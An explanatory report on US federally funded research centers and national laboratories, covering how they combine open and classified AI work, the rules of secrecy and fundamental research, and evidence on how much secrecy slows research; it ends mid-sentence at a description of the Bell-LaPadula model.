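# National laboratories and federally funded research centers as bridges between open and classified AI work

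## What are national laboratories and federally funded research centers?

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are American research institutions funded by a government agency under a long-term agreement and run by a university, nonprofit or company. The best known are Department of Energy national laboratories such as Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs another FFRDC, Lincoln Laboratory, for the Pentagon. Many FFRDCs employ people with security clearances to do secret work and, under the same management, publish papers, release software and collaborate with outsiders. This mix makes them unusual in artificial intelligence, where companies and universities develop most of the technology outside classified programs.

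The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, keeps the official register, the *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), which had 41 entries in February 2026. Twelve agencies sponsor the centers, which means they fund them, set their missions and answer for their use. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a background paper for Congress, sorts the 41 by activity: 26 are research and development laboratories, which invent and prototype technology; 10 are study and analysis centers, which advise on policy and strategy; and 5 are systems engineering and integration centers, which help agencies specify, choose and test complex systems. The Energy Department sponsors 16, and the Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, sponsors 10.

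The centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, 98.4% of it federal money, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. By Gallo's figures, the centers' share of all federally financed research rose from 5% in 1953 to 17% in 2024.

"National laboratory" is a narrower term than "federally funded research and development center" (FFRDC). The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and 16 of them are FFRDCs. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the department runs itself.

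### The legal form

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, sets out the rules for FFRDCs in section 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. An FFRDC meets a "special long-term research or development need" that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. Unlike an ordinary contractor, it gets access for this work to government data, suppliers' sensitive and proprietary data, and federal employees and facilities. In return, it must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.

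Access to government and company information would give a center an unfair edge in bidding, so the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* requires sponsors to forbid a center from competing with other organizations for federal contracts, except for the contract to operate an FFRDC. This lets a company show an unreleased product to a center's engineers without helping a rival bidder. The ban need not cover the parent organization, so MIT's campus departments may compete for federal work that Lincoln Laboratory cannot bid on. A center may also work for agencies other than its sponsor if its agreement allows this and the private sector cannot supply the work.

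Agreements run for at most five years, but sponsors can renew them after a review, and the relationships tend to last. Gallo notes that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Under the Department of Energy's *Sponsoring agreements*, the department's operating contracts serve as the agreements. A rewrite of the purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), moves the FFRDC provisions to a new subpart 35.4, but the official edition of March 2026 still has them under the old number.

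An FFRDC's staff work for its operator and are not civil servants. Staff at Los Alamos work for Triad National Security, a partnership of the Battelle Memorial Institute, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. Staff at Sandia work for a subsidiary of Honeywell. Gallo traces this arrangement to the Second World War and to the still-common belief that inflexible federal rules make it hard to recruit and keep scientists. Because contractors run the centers, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply.

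Observers disagree about how much of that flexibility survives. In a 2013 report that Gallo cites, three think tanks with different politics (the Heritage Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) complained that hundreds of Energy Department staff were double-checking decisions that belonged to research teams and laboratory managers. The department had some reason to watch closely. In 2004, Los Alamos closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after classified data was mishandled and a laser accident partially blinded a student.

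Size is the tighter constraint on the Pentagon's FFRDCs. Congress caps the staff-years they may work for the department, and every year since 1993 it has barred the department from founding new ones. In 2018, defense officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that demand was significantly greater than the cap and that they were deferring work to later years. Funding alone therefore does not ensure that a Pentagon office can get more AI research from its FFRDC.

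Like FFRDCs, university affiliated research centers (UARCs) have long-term relationships with their sponsors, receive money without competition and handle sensitive information. There are 15, all with Pentagon sponsors. Unlike an FFRDC, a UARC must belong to a university and have education as part of its mission, and it has more freedom to compete for public and private contracts. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, a well-known UARC, has worked for the Navy since 1942. It does both secret and open research, much as Lincoln Laboratory does, but it is not on the FFRDC list.

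### From mostly open to mostly classified

Some FFRDCs do little or no classified work, such as the National Science Foundation's observatories and atmospheric research laboratory. The large national laboratories vary widely in how much of their work is classified, but this is hard to measure because the annual federal survey of FFRDCs doesn't cover it. The survey does record what kind of research each center does and which agencies pay for it. The table uses those data, from NCSES's *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026), as rough proxies and lists the laboratories from most open to most classified.

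| Laboratory | R&D spending, FY2025 | Basic research, share of spending | Defense and Homeland Security, share of federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley | $1.2 billion | 91% | 2% |
| Argonne | $1.2 billion | 19% | 4% |
| Oak Ridge | $2.3 billion | 46% | 5% |
| Pacific Northwest | $1.6 billion | 19% | 20% |
| Lawrence Livermore | $2.2 billion | 6% | 19% |
| Los Alamos | $4.1 billion | 8% | 3% |
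| Sandia | $4.7 billion | 4% | 29% |

Lawrence Berkeley, in the hills above UC Berkeley, does no classified research. Argonne, outside Chicago, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, are mainly open science laboratories with large public supercomputers, but both also have national security programs. Argonne's low share of basic research probably reflects applied work on energy and computing more than secrecy. Pacific Northwest, in Washington State, is nearer the middle of the range between open and classified work, and gets a fifth of its federal money from the Defense and Homeland Security departments.

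Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), are at the classified end. The NNSA is the part of the Energy Department that oversees nuclear weapons. Livermore and Los Alamos design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other components of the weapons. Together the three account for about a third of all FFRDC research spending. The 3% figure for Los Alamos is a misleading sign of openness because the Energy Department itself funds the lab's weapons work. All three also publish a good deal of unclassified science.

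About $503 million of the centers' federal funding in 2025 came from agencies that the survey does not list. NCSES says some of these sources are unidentified for security reasons.

Outside the Energy Department, five organizations matter most here. MITRE, a nonprofit engineering organization, runs six FFRDCs. The largest is the Pentagon's National Security Engineering Center, and the others serve civilian agencies and homeland security. Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT operates in Lexington, Massachusetts, develops and prototypes defense technology and gets 94% of its federal money from the Defense Department. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh is much smaller, at $157 million a year, and works on software and cybersecurity, mainly for the Pentagon. RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization, runs four study and analysis centers, three for the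 Pentagon and one for the Department of Homeland Security. The Institute for Defense Analyses runs three FFRDCs. One studies defense questions for the Pentagon, one does mathematics and computing for the National Security Agency, and one advises on science policy.

### How secrecy works

A document can be subject to several controls at once. The most familiar is the classification level. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, grades national security information by the harm its release could do. Information is Confidential if release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. An official with the proper authority must make that judgment, or staff must apply one already made by such an official.

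The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is classified from the moment it exists because of its subject, without anyone having to decide that it should be. It remains Restricted Data until the government declassifies it or removes it from the category. A physicist who works out a new weapon detail on a whiteboard has therefore created Restricted Data. In principle, the same applies to a detail that an AI model generates, which is one reason the NNSA laboratories have to be careful about where they run such models.

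A person needs a clearance to see classified information. A clearance is an official finding, made after a background investigation, that the person may receive information up to a stated level. The Pentagon grants Secret and Top Secret clearances. The Energy Department has its own, called L and Q, and Q is required for the more sensitive Restricted Data. Clearances take time to get and, with narrow exceptions, go only to US citizens.

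To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know, meaning that their assigned task requires the information. Compartmentalization formalizes this rule by dividing information into categories, each with its own list of approved people. Intelligence sources and methods fall under Sensitive Compartmented Information, some military projects are special access programs, and the Energy Department sorts certain weapon data into "Sigma" categories. Two colleagues with the same clearance and adjoining offices may therefore be unable to discuss their work with each other. These barriers between researchers add to the separation that classification creates between a laboratory and the outside world, and an open research program in the same building does not obviously remove them.

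Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is material that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, such as personal records and some technical data. People don't need a clearance to handle it, but a laboratory cannot freely post it online.

Export control is a separate body of law. The State Department licenses exports of military items, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. Both regimes cover technical information as well as hardware. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. At a laboratory with an international staff, these rules can limit who may join a project even when it involves no classified information.

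### The rule that keeps fundamental research open

The principle on the open side comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. Officials then feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American science for military use. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had found that much technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that open scientific communication had contributed little to this.

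The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories. The term means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." Where national security requires control, the mechanism is classification. Before awarding a grant or contract, the funding agency must decide whether to classify the work, and it must review its awards periodically. Unclassified research is free of restrictions on its conduct or reporting, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes."

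That last exception is wide, because export controls and Restricted Data both rest on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary from the period, acknowledged that academics were relieved but identified a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum that would let the administration reassert control. The directive's protection also depends on how an institution behaves. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a guide for the university's researchers, warns that work no longer qualifies as fundamental research once it carries limits on publication or on access by foreign nationals. A laboratory that accepts a sponsor's right to block a paper thus gives up the protection, even if nothing in the paper is secret.

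A single AI project often includes both open and classified work. A paper on a better way to train neural networks is normally fundamental research. If the same team applies the method to classified weapons data, the resulting model inherits the data's classification, and the team can publish the method but not the model.

NSDD-189 still largely governs federal research policy after forty years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025). The report cites a 2024 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, that found the directive's principles still valid despite the rise of China and the growing military importance of commercial technology. Since the directive was issued, agencies have added "research security" measures, namely disclosure rules, training, and bans on joining certain foreign talent programs. These measures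 address researchers' relationships with foreign governments and do not restrict the content of the research.

Federal research security measures are still multiplying. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced new protections for the fundamental research it funds (*The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*). The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) calls for protecting sensitive science without "unduly slowing the pace of innovation." Researchers doubt that agencies have found that balance. McKenzie (2026) reported in December, in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, that the National Science Foundation had dropped some of its most controversial grant proposals but still faced calls to revise its research security policies.

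### The question

All of these rules are based on the assumption that openness is productive and that secrecy hinders research. Researchers who work openly can build on one another's results, have strangers find their mistakes, and recruit from the whole world, and classification limits all three. A hybrid institution may recover some of these benefits, because its cleared staff can read, publish and hire through the open side and apply what they learn to the classified work.

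Suppose that secrecy reduces a research program's productivity by a fraction *L* compared with working in the open, and that the open side of a hybrid institution recovers a fraction *m* of that loss, called the institution's offset share. The remaining loss is (1 − *m*)*L*. If *L* were 40% and *m* were one half, for instance, the program would be 20% less productive than its open counterpart. National laboratories and similar institutions would avoid most of the loss from secrecy in AI if *m* were greater than one half.

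## How much does secrecy slow research?

Nobody has a reliable figure for *L*, the share of productivity lost to secrecy, in AI research. Economists have estimated the effects of secrecy or isolation on wartime inventions, on patents from the 1980s and 1990s, and on university science after 1914. Secrecy hurts both outsiders, who cannot use a result they never see, and cleared researchers, who lose critics, colleagues and tools. *L* covers only the harm to cleared researchers, but much of the best data is about outsiders.

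### How secrecy does its damage

Most scientific advances are small additions to other people's results, and nobody can predict who will make the next one. Classifying a result prevents researchers without access from building on it. Quist (2002), in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter for the Energy Department staff who decide what to classify, notes that other fields can lose too. X-rays, for example, were discovered in physics and later used to treat cancer. A laboratory whose result is classified also loses, because outsiders cannot make improvements that it could then use.

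Outsiders may spend time and money rediscovering a secret result. This is likely at the frontier, where several groups often reach the same discovery at once. In March and April 1939, teams in New York, Paris and the Soviet Union each worked out roughly how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. In the 1980s, astronomers reinvented the laser guide star, an artificial star for sharpening telescope images, after American military researchers had devised it in secret. Classification is meant partly to make adversaries repeat the work, but Americans without access end up repeating it too, and compartmentalization may lead colleagues in the same institution to do the same.

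Secret work also gets less criticism. The few people with access to a classified project may have a stake in it or lack the right expertise. Quist gives the example of the Royal Navy, which chose an inferior system for aiming its ships' guns in 1912 and 1913. Secrecy was a major reason for the choice, which hurt the navy badly at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. In AI, outsiders often find errors by rerunning released code or trying a released model on new data, which they cannot do with a classified model.

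Open laboratories get much of their outside news through "gatekeepers", well-connected colleagues who follow the field and pass on what matters. Quist reports no sign of gatekeepers in classified fields, where information travels mostly in written reports. Open researchers at a hybrid institution seem well placed to fill this role, but need-to-know rules may stop cleared scientists from describing their problems to them, leaving the open researchers unable to tell which outside results would help.

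Secrecy makes recruiting harder because scientists want the respect of their peers, which they earn largely by publishing. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons laboratories, complained that it had trouble hiring as long as many scientists believed they would be allowed to do only classified work. Citizenship rules shrink the pool of candidates further, a serious restriction for AI because many of the field's researchers in the United States come from abroad.

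Cleared researchers may also get new tools late. A classified network has no connection to the public internet, so someone has to approve each piece of software and carry it across. The older literature on secrecy has little about this, perhaps because a physicist in 1950 could use the same oscilloscope for classified and open work. AI researchers depend on software libraries and models that developers replace within months, so a year's delay can leave cleared researchers using tools that their colleagues outside have already abandoned.

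Security also takes money and working time. Quist cites an estimate that it accounts for up to half the cost of a classified development project, but warns that nobody has quantified such costs well. A serious lapse can stop work altogether, as it did at Los Alamos in 2004.

### What outsiders lose

American law allows the patent office to issue secrecy orders, which withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. Because the office later lifts most of these orders, economists can compare inventions that were once secret with similar ones that were never secret.

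The U.S. Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the Second World War, on roughly one in 25 patent applications. They covered inventions in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office lifted most of the orders still in force on November 30, 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate how longer secrecy affected later invention.

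Gross identified 6,353 secret applications that eventually became patents and counted how often later patents cited them. Patent examiners added most citations in that period, so a citation indicates closely related later work but does not prove that the later inventor had read the earlier patent. Officials had chosen important inventions for secrecy, and these would have attracted more citations anyway, so Gross compared secret patents with open ones of the same technical class and filing year and examined how the citation gap changed between 1940 and 1945.

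Among secret patents by inventors outside the government's wartime research program, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, and they received about 1.65 times as many citations. Most of the difference came from citing patents filed three or four years afterward, and then it faded. Long secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on invention for a time without permanently suppressing the original ideas.

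Firms that received many of the orders also tended to stop patenting in the affected technologies, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without a government research contract reacted most. Gross searched the product catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs, compared with about 10% of the terms from ordinary patents. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

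Gross's most interesting result for hybrid institutions is that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to patents from contractors of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran the wartime research program. These contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, so controlled sharing among trusted people may have prevented much of the loss. The data do not prove that explanation, because contractors also had a government customer who wanted the follow-on work. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret much longer.

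The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended the wartime power to keep inventions secret into peacetime. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they examined the older patents that each secret invention built on. When an inventor openly extends an older idea, others may notice and build on it too, so the older idea should attract fewer followers if the extension is secret.

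They matched these older patents with others that had led to open inventions. The matched patents had the same technical class, filing year and number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order. The main comparison used only orders lasting more than three years, which left 505 older patents that had led to secret inventions and 1,244 that had led to open ones.

While the orders were in force, patents in the secret group received 1.35 fewer citations on average than those in the open group, which de Rassenfosse and colleagues report as a 41% drop. The drop was 45% when they kept counting until five years after publication. A statistical model better suited to counts gives drops of 29% and 33% for the same two periods. The 41% figure is relative to the average of both groups, and the drop is about 36% relative to the open group alone.

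De Rassenfosse and colleagues also checked secrecy orders that lasted less than a year. Patents then took about two years to appear anyway, so these orders delayed nothing and should have had no effect, and they found none. They also found fewer later patents with text similar to that of patents that secrecy had delayed, which makes the main result less likely to be a quirk of citation habits.

Government ties were again associated with smaller losses. Citations from Defense Department research contractors fell by 27% of their average during the secrecy period, compared with 72% for citations from everyone else. Contractors may have heard about the secret work through cleared channels. Their defense contracts may also have kept them working on the same technology regardless.

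Neither patent study gives a value of *L* for AI. Both measure how much less other people built on an invention, and a 40% fall in follow-on patents does not mean that researchers working in secret were 40% less productive. Patents are also a poor record of AI research, which spreads mainly through papers, code and released models. AI also moves faster than the technologies in these studies, and three years of secrecy would cover several generations of models. Secrecy might slow AI research more if a method is useless by the time it is released, or less if someone else finds it within months. There is no good way to scale the patent results to AI without knowing which happens more often.

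### What isolated researchers lose

The First World War provides better evidence of what happens when politics cuts researchers off from their colleagues. In 1914 the scientific world split into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Journals arrived late or not at all, and organizers canceled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted German and Austrian scientists, which prolonged the split well into the 1920s.

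Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, combined worldwide lists of university scientists with the contents of 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's papers from before World War I did not fall in the same way, so most scientists probably didn't know about the new work, rather than refusing to cite the enemy.

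Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing scientists who had relied on leading research from the enemy camp with scientists who had relied on leading research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on German work, and American biologists much less. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in top journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who, like the biochemists, had relied on enemy research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

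Access to the best work mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, scientists of above-average productivity lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest. A laboratory that isolates excellent researchers may therefore lose more output than one that isolates ordinary researchers.

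The 30% figure is closer to *L* than the patent results are, because it describes the isolated researchers' own output. It probably overstates one part of the loss, because cleared researchers can still read everything that outsiders publish, while an American biochemist in 1916 often could not get the German journals. Cleared researchers mainly lose the chance to discuss their own problems and have strangers check their answers, and the data on wartime journals cannot separate that loss from the loss of reading. AI companies also keep many of their training methods to themselves, so even a fully open university group doesn't know some of the most advanced methods, and the open side of a hybrid institution can bring in only what outsiders are willing to share.

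### What defense scientists concluded in 1970

The Defense Science Board (1970), a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, set up a task force to consider whether the military classified too much technical information. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it. The other eight members included Edward Teller, a principal designer of the hydrogen bomb, so the panel was not made up of people unfamiliar with weapons work or opposed to it.

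The task force concluded that the Pentagon could usefully cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital. It thought "special access" limits, a strict form of compartmentalization, were more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs. It also heard that highly classified laboratories were having more trouble recruiting the best people. One member predicted that American weapons research would become "little better than mediocre" if the trend continued for another decade.

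A Defense Science Board task force illustrated the benefits of openness with computers and microwave electronics, where the American lead grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946. Work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up after a similar decision in the mid-1950s. The task force also doubted that transistors would have developed so well in secret.

These are informed opinions, not measurements. The task force had little time or staff, and its examples lack a comparison group. Computing, for instance, would surely have grown after 1946 under almost any policy. The task force's advice on when to classify work is more useful for AI than its 90% figure. It argued that research and early development should be open, and that classification makes most sense as a project approaches the "blueprint" stage. For AI, this would mean that a laboratory publishes a training method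 but classifies a weapons model built with it.

### Was the Manhattan Project an exception?

The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample to the claim that secrecy severely slows research. It was highly secret, yet it produced the first atomic bombs in about three years.

General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, relied on strict compartmentalization, which allowed workers to discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. The Nuclear Museum sums up the rule for most of them as "Stick to your knitting!" Some scientists objected strongly. Leo Szilard, who had worked with Enrico Fermi on the first nuclear chain reaction, opposed the policy so openly that he spent the war as "something of a pariah", according to a Department of Energy history.

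Los Alamos had looser rules. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, accepted tight controls against leaks but insisted on free discussion within the laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes his policy, settled by June 1943, of letting people see any document that would help them work more effectively. Nobody regulated conversation, though managers urged people to think before they spoke. The laboratory also held a colloquium, which soon became weekly, where scientists from different groups discussed technical problems.

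Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they agreed that scientists could attend and technicians could not. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge sites, even though Los Alamos needed this information.

The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that compartmentalization is harmless, because the people working on some of its hardest scientific problems had unusually open internal rules. Groves thought security was worth some loss in scientific work, but he acknowledged the loss. In 1946 he told a Senate committee that scientists do better work when they know more about their own and related fields, and that security was in some cases reducing their ability to do their best.

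A well-known story from Los Alamos seems to show how much secrecy could slow research. The physicist Richard Feynman took charge of the staff who ran calculations on IBM punch-card machines and got permission to tell them what the work was for. Their output then rose tenfold, according to Shortform's *Richard Feynman, The Manhattan Project, and a New World*, a summary of Feynman's recollections. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports a smaller gain, with the time for each calculation of an implosion, the inward blast that sets off a plutonium bomb, falling from three months to less than three weeks.

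Knowing the purpose may not explain the whole increase in output. A Department of Energy account credits Feynman with a system of color-coded cards that let the staff run several calculations in parallel, which would have raised output on its own. In the Shortform version, though, the workers themselves devised ways to handle several problems at once after they learned what they were working on. If so, the new method resulted partly from the openness. The story suggests that secrecy slowed the work, but it cannot support an estimate of how much.

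Quist offers a better explanation for the Manhattan Project's success, which is that most of the world's leading nuclear physicists and chemists worked on it, including recent refugees from Germany, Austria and Italy and a contingent from Britain. They had less need for outside critics because the likely critics were already colleagues. No classified AI program has this advantage, because most leading AI researchers work for companies and universities, and many could not get a clearance.

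Wartime secrecy had benefits. German scientists mismeasured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and gave up on it as a reactor material. American scientists had the correct value and withheld it, and the United States built its first reactors with graphite, a form of carbon. Sharing information freely within a laboratory also carried a risk. Two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, independently passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A laboratory that relaxes compartmentalization to recover productivity has to accept a greater risk of such leaks.

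### A yardstick for the offset share

Some simple arithmetic makes it easier to compare institutions. The loss that remains after the open side's help is *L*(1 − *m*), so classified work runs at this fraction of the open rate:

1 − *L*(1 − *m*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 0.3. This is close to the 30% drop that Iaria and colleagues found among isolated scientists, but nobody has shown that the same number applies to cleared AI researchers. The table gives results for several values of *m*. The last column assumes that 60% of an institution's work is classified and that its open work loses nothing.

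| Offset share, *m* | Classified work, relative to open rate | Average for the whole institution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, an institution would have to run its classified work at more than 85% of the speed of its open work to avoid most of the slowdown from secrecy.

The average for the whole institution can be misleading. At *m* = 0.5 it is 0.91, even though the secret work is 15% below the open rate. The average also depends heavily on the share of work that is secret. A laboratory with only 20% classified work would average 0.94, higher than the first laboratory, even if *m* were zero and it did nothing to help its cleared staff. Counts of a laboratory's papers, prizes or software releases are therefore poor measures of *m*. Tracking which people, methods and tools cross from the open side to the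 classified side, and how long they take, would give better evidence.

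## How do the Energy Department's laboratories run open and classified work side by side?

Scientists at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories can do open and classified research in the same week, and the laboratories buy similar computers for both. People, software and methods move into classified work fairly easily, but results come out slowly, and some can never be released.

### Staff, postdocs and internal funds

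Laboratory scientists charge their hours to projects, and one person can work on several. A machine-learning specialist with a Q clearance might spend three days a week on weapon simulations and two on an open materials project with university colleagues. The specialist hears about new methods through the open project and can see which ones would help with the simulations, and so can act as a gatekeeper without describing the secret work to an uncleared colleague.

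Many scientists come to classified work through postdoctoral jobs, temporary research posts for people with recent doctorates. A postdoc on an unclassified project needs no clearance at first and can publish, attend conferences and build a reputation for two or three years. If the laboratory then offers a permanent job on weapons work, the government can investigate the postdoc's background while the open research continues. Foreign postdocs generally cannot follow this route unless they become citizens, so the laboratories employ strong AI researchers they cannot move to classified projects.

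Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) funds much of the open research at the weapons laboratories. Congress allows each laboratory to spend a few percent of its budget on research that its scientists propose and its managers select. The laboratory raises the money by adding a charge to the work it does for sponsors. The weapons program is the largest sponsor at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, so it pays the largest share. Some LDRD projects are classified, but many lead to openly published papers and pay postdocs' salaries. In return, the weapons program gets recruits and methods already tested in open research.

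Open research also takes time away from classified work. The specialist's two open days help the weapons program only if they make the three classified days more productive. The offset share is meant to measure that gain per hour of classified work.

### Review before publication

Laboratory employees must submit their papers for review before publishing them, even when the project involved nothing secret. A trained reviewer compares the draft with classification guides, which list the classified facts in each subject. Other staff check for export-controlled technology and for inventions the laboratory may want to patent. An approved document gets a release number, such as the LA-UR-25-30515 at the end of the announcement of two new supercomputers by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

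Reviewing a paper on image recognition is mostly paperwork. The review is harder when the author also works on weapons, because several harmless facts can together reveal a secret. For example, a reader who knows about the author's weapons work might figure out why the laboratory cares about a certain metal at a certain pressure. Authors who want to avoid a long review may leave out details that outsiders would find useful.

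Scientists have complained about these reviews since the laboratories' early days. Manley (1950), in the Physics Today article *Secret science*, explained the system to researchers who "had to stand by helplessly" while officials processed their papers. The article lists the grounds that an early committee considered for releasing atomic research, including that people outside the Manhattan Project already largely knew the information, that others could easily get it through theory or a minor experiment, and that publication would advance the country's position in science or technology. Most general machine-learning techniques would qualify on the second ground, since a competent outside group could rediscover them with modest effort.

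Some prepublication reviews are unrelated to secrecy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Using El Capitan Systems* asks people who used pre-release software on this family of computers to submit their results before making them public. The request also covers the open machines, so it probably concerns suppliers' unfinished products.

### Shared software

Open-source programs handle some of the most basic tasks on El Capitan, Livermore's largest classified computer. Flux assigns jobs to processors, and Spindle helps very large jobs start. Without Spindle, thousands of processors would search the shared file system for the same software libraries at once, delaying the job and slowing the system for everyone else. Spindle copies the files the job needs to storage close to the processors, and the job loads those copies. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports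 that El Capitan is the first computer to run Spindle by default and that staff tuned it partly for AI work.

Neither program contains weapons information, so Livermore can develop both in public, accept corrections from people outside the lab, and install the improved versions on its classified computers.

The physics codes are more sensitive, so the laboratories publish "proxy applications" for them. These are small programs that do the same kind of arithmetic as the restricted codes but leave out the sensitive physics and data. Two of Livermore's, Quicksilver and Kripke, imitate codes that track particles through matter. Both were among the tests El Capitan had to pass before the laboratory accepted it. Chip company engineers can tune their products on a proxy without clearances, and this tuning also makes the weapons codes run faster.

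Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also says that coordination with the Exascale Computing Project, a large and mostly open Energy Department program, prepared the software that the laboratory's national security codes needed on El Capitan. Its assessment doesn't include an estimate of the time saved.

### Paired computers

El Capitan has an open counterpart, Tuolumne. ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* reports that the two are installed next to each other. They use the same design, so a scientist can write and debug a program on Tuolumne and run it on El Capitan with few changes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives El Capitan's speed as 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 quintillion calculations a second, and Tuolumne's as 288 petaflops, about a tenth as much. Researchers compete for time on the laboratory's systems through internal programs,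 and outside collaborators can buy time on some of them.

Livermore's cleared scientists have more raw computing power than their colleagues who do unclassified work. Secrecy limits their access to people and software more than their access to hardware.

El Capitan's first users reached it through the Collaboration Zone, Livermore's most open network, after the manufacturer, HPE, installed it in spring 2024. Livermore accepted the finished machine in October 2024 and moved it to the classified environment in March 2025. Before the move, staff had to show that at least three unclassified codes ran on it. One of these, Ares, simulated the mixing of fluids on a grid of 97.5 billion zones. Using 2,048 of El Capitan's nodes, the separate units that make up the machine, Ares achieved four times the throughput it had with 4,096 nodes of Sierra, the previous flagship.

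Running unclassified work first let engineers find faults in El Capitan while suppliers and uncleared staff could still help directly. But for the five months after acceptance, cleared scientists could run only unclassified problems on it. The move to classified work is normally permanent, because a computer's storage may retain traces of any Restricted Data it has held. Open researchers lost access to El Capitan in March 2025 but kept access to Tuolumne.

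Los Alamos plans a similar pair of supercomputers, both built by HPE with Nvidia processors. Mission will do only classified work and replace the Crossroads machine. Vision will do unclassified work, including Laboratory Directed Research and Development projects, and the laboratory expects its AI capabilities to be similar to Mission's. Vision will take over the unclassified work of Venado, a 2024 machine that Los Alamos has since moved to a classified network to run OpenAI's models.

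Neither Mission nor Vision was complete in late 2026. In October 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory expected both supercomputers to operate in 2027 if Congress funded them. By July 2026, the laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) gave 2027 and 2028 for full deployment, as did NNSA (2026). The first part of Mission, called Starlight, was due in late 2026. A third machine, Veritas, will arrive with the other two and serve Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) projects.

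A middle tier between the open and classified machines handles sensitive but unclassified information. Livermore has smaller El Capitan-type computers on a "restricted zone" network with tighter access rules. Microsoft says Sandia has a private AI service for such data that runs on Microsoft's cloud and uses OpenAI's models.

### Why code goes in more easily than it comes out

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE put the basic rule for computers that hold secrets into mathematical form. Information may move from a place *a* to a place *b* only if

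level(*a*) ≤ level(*b*)

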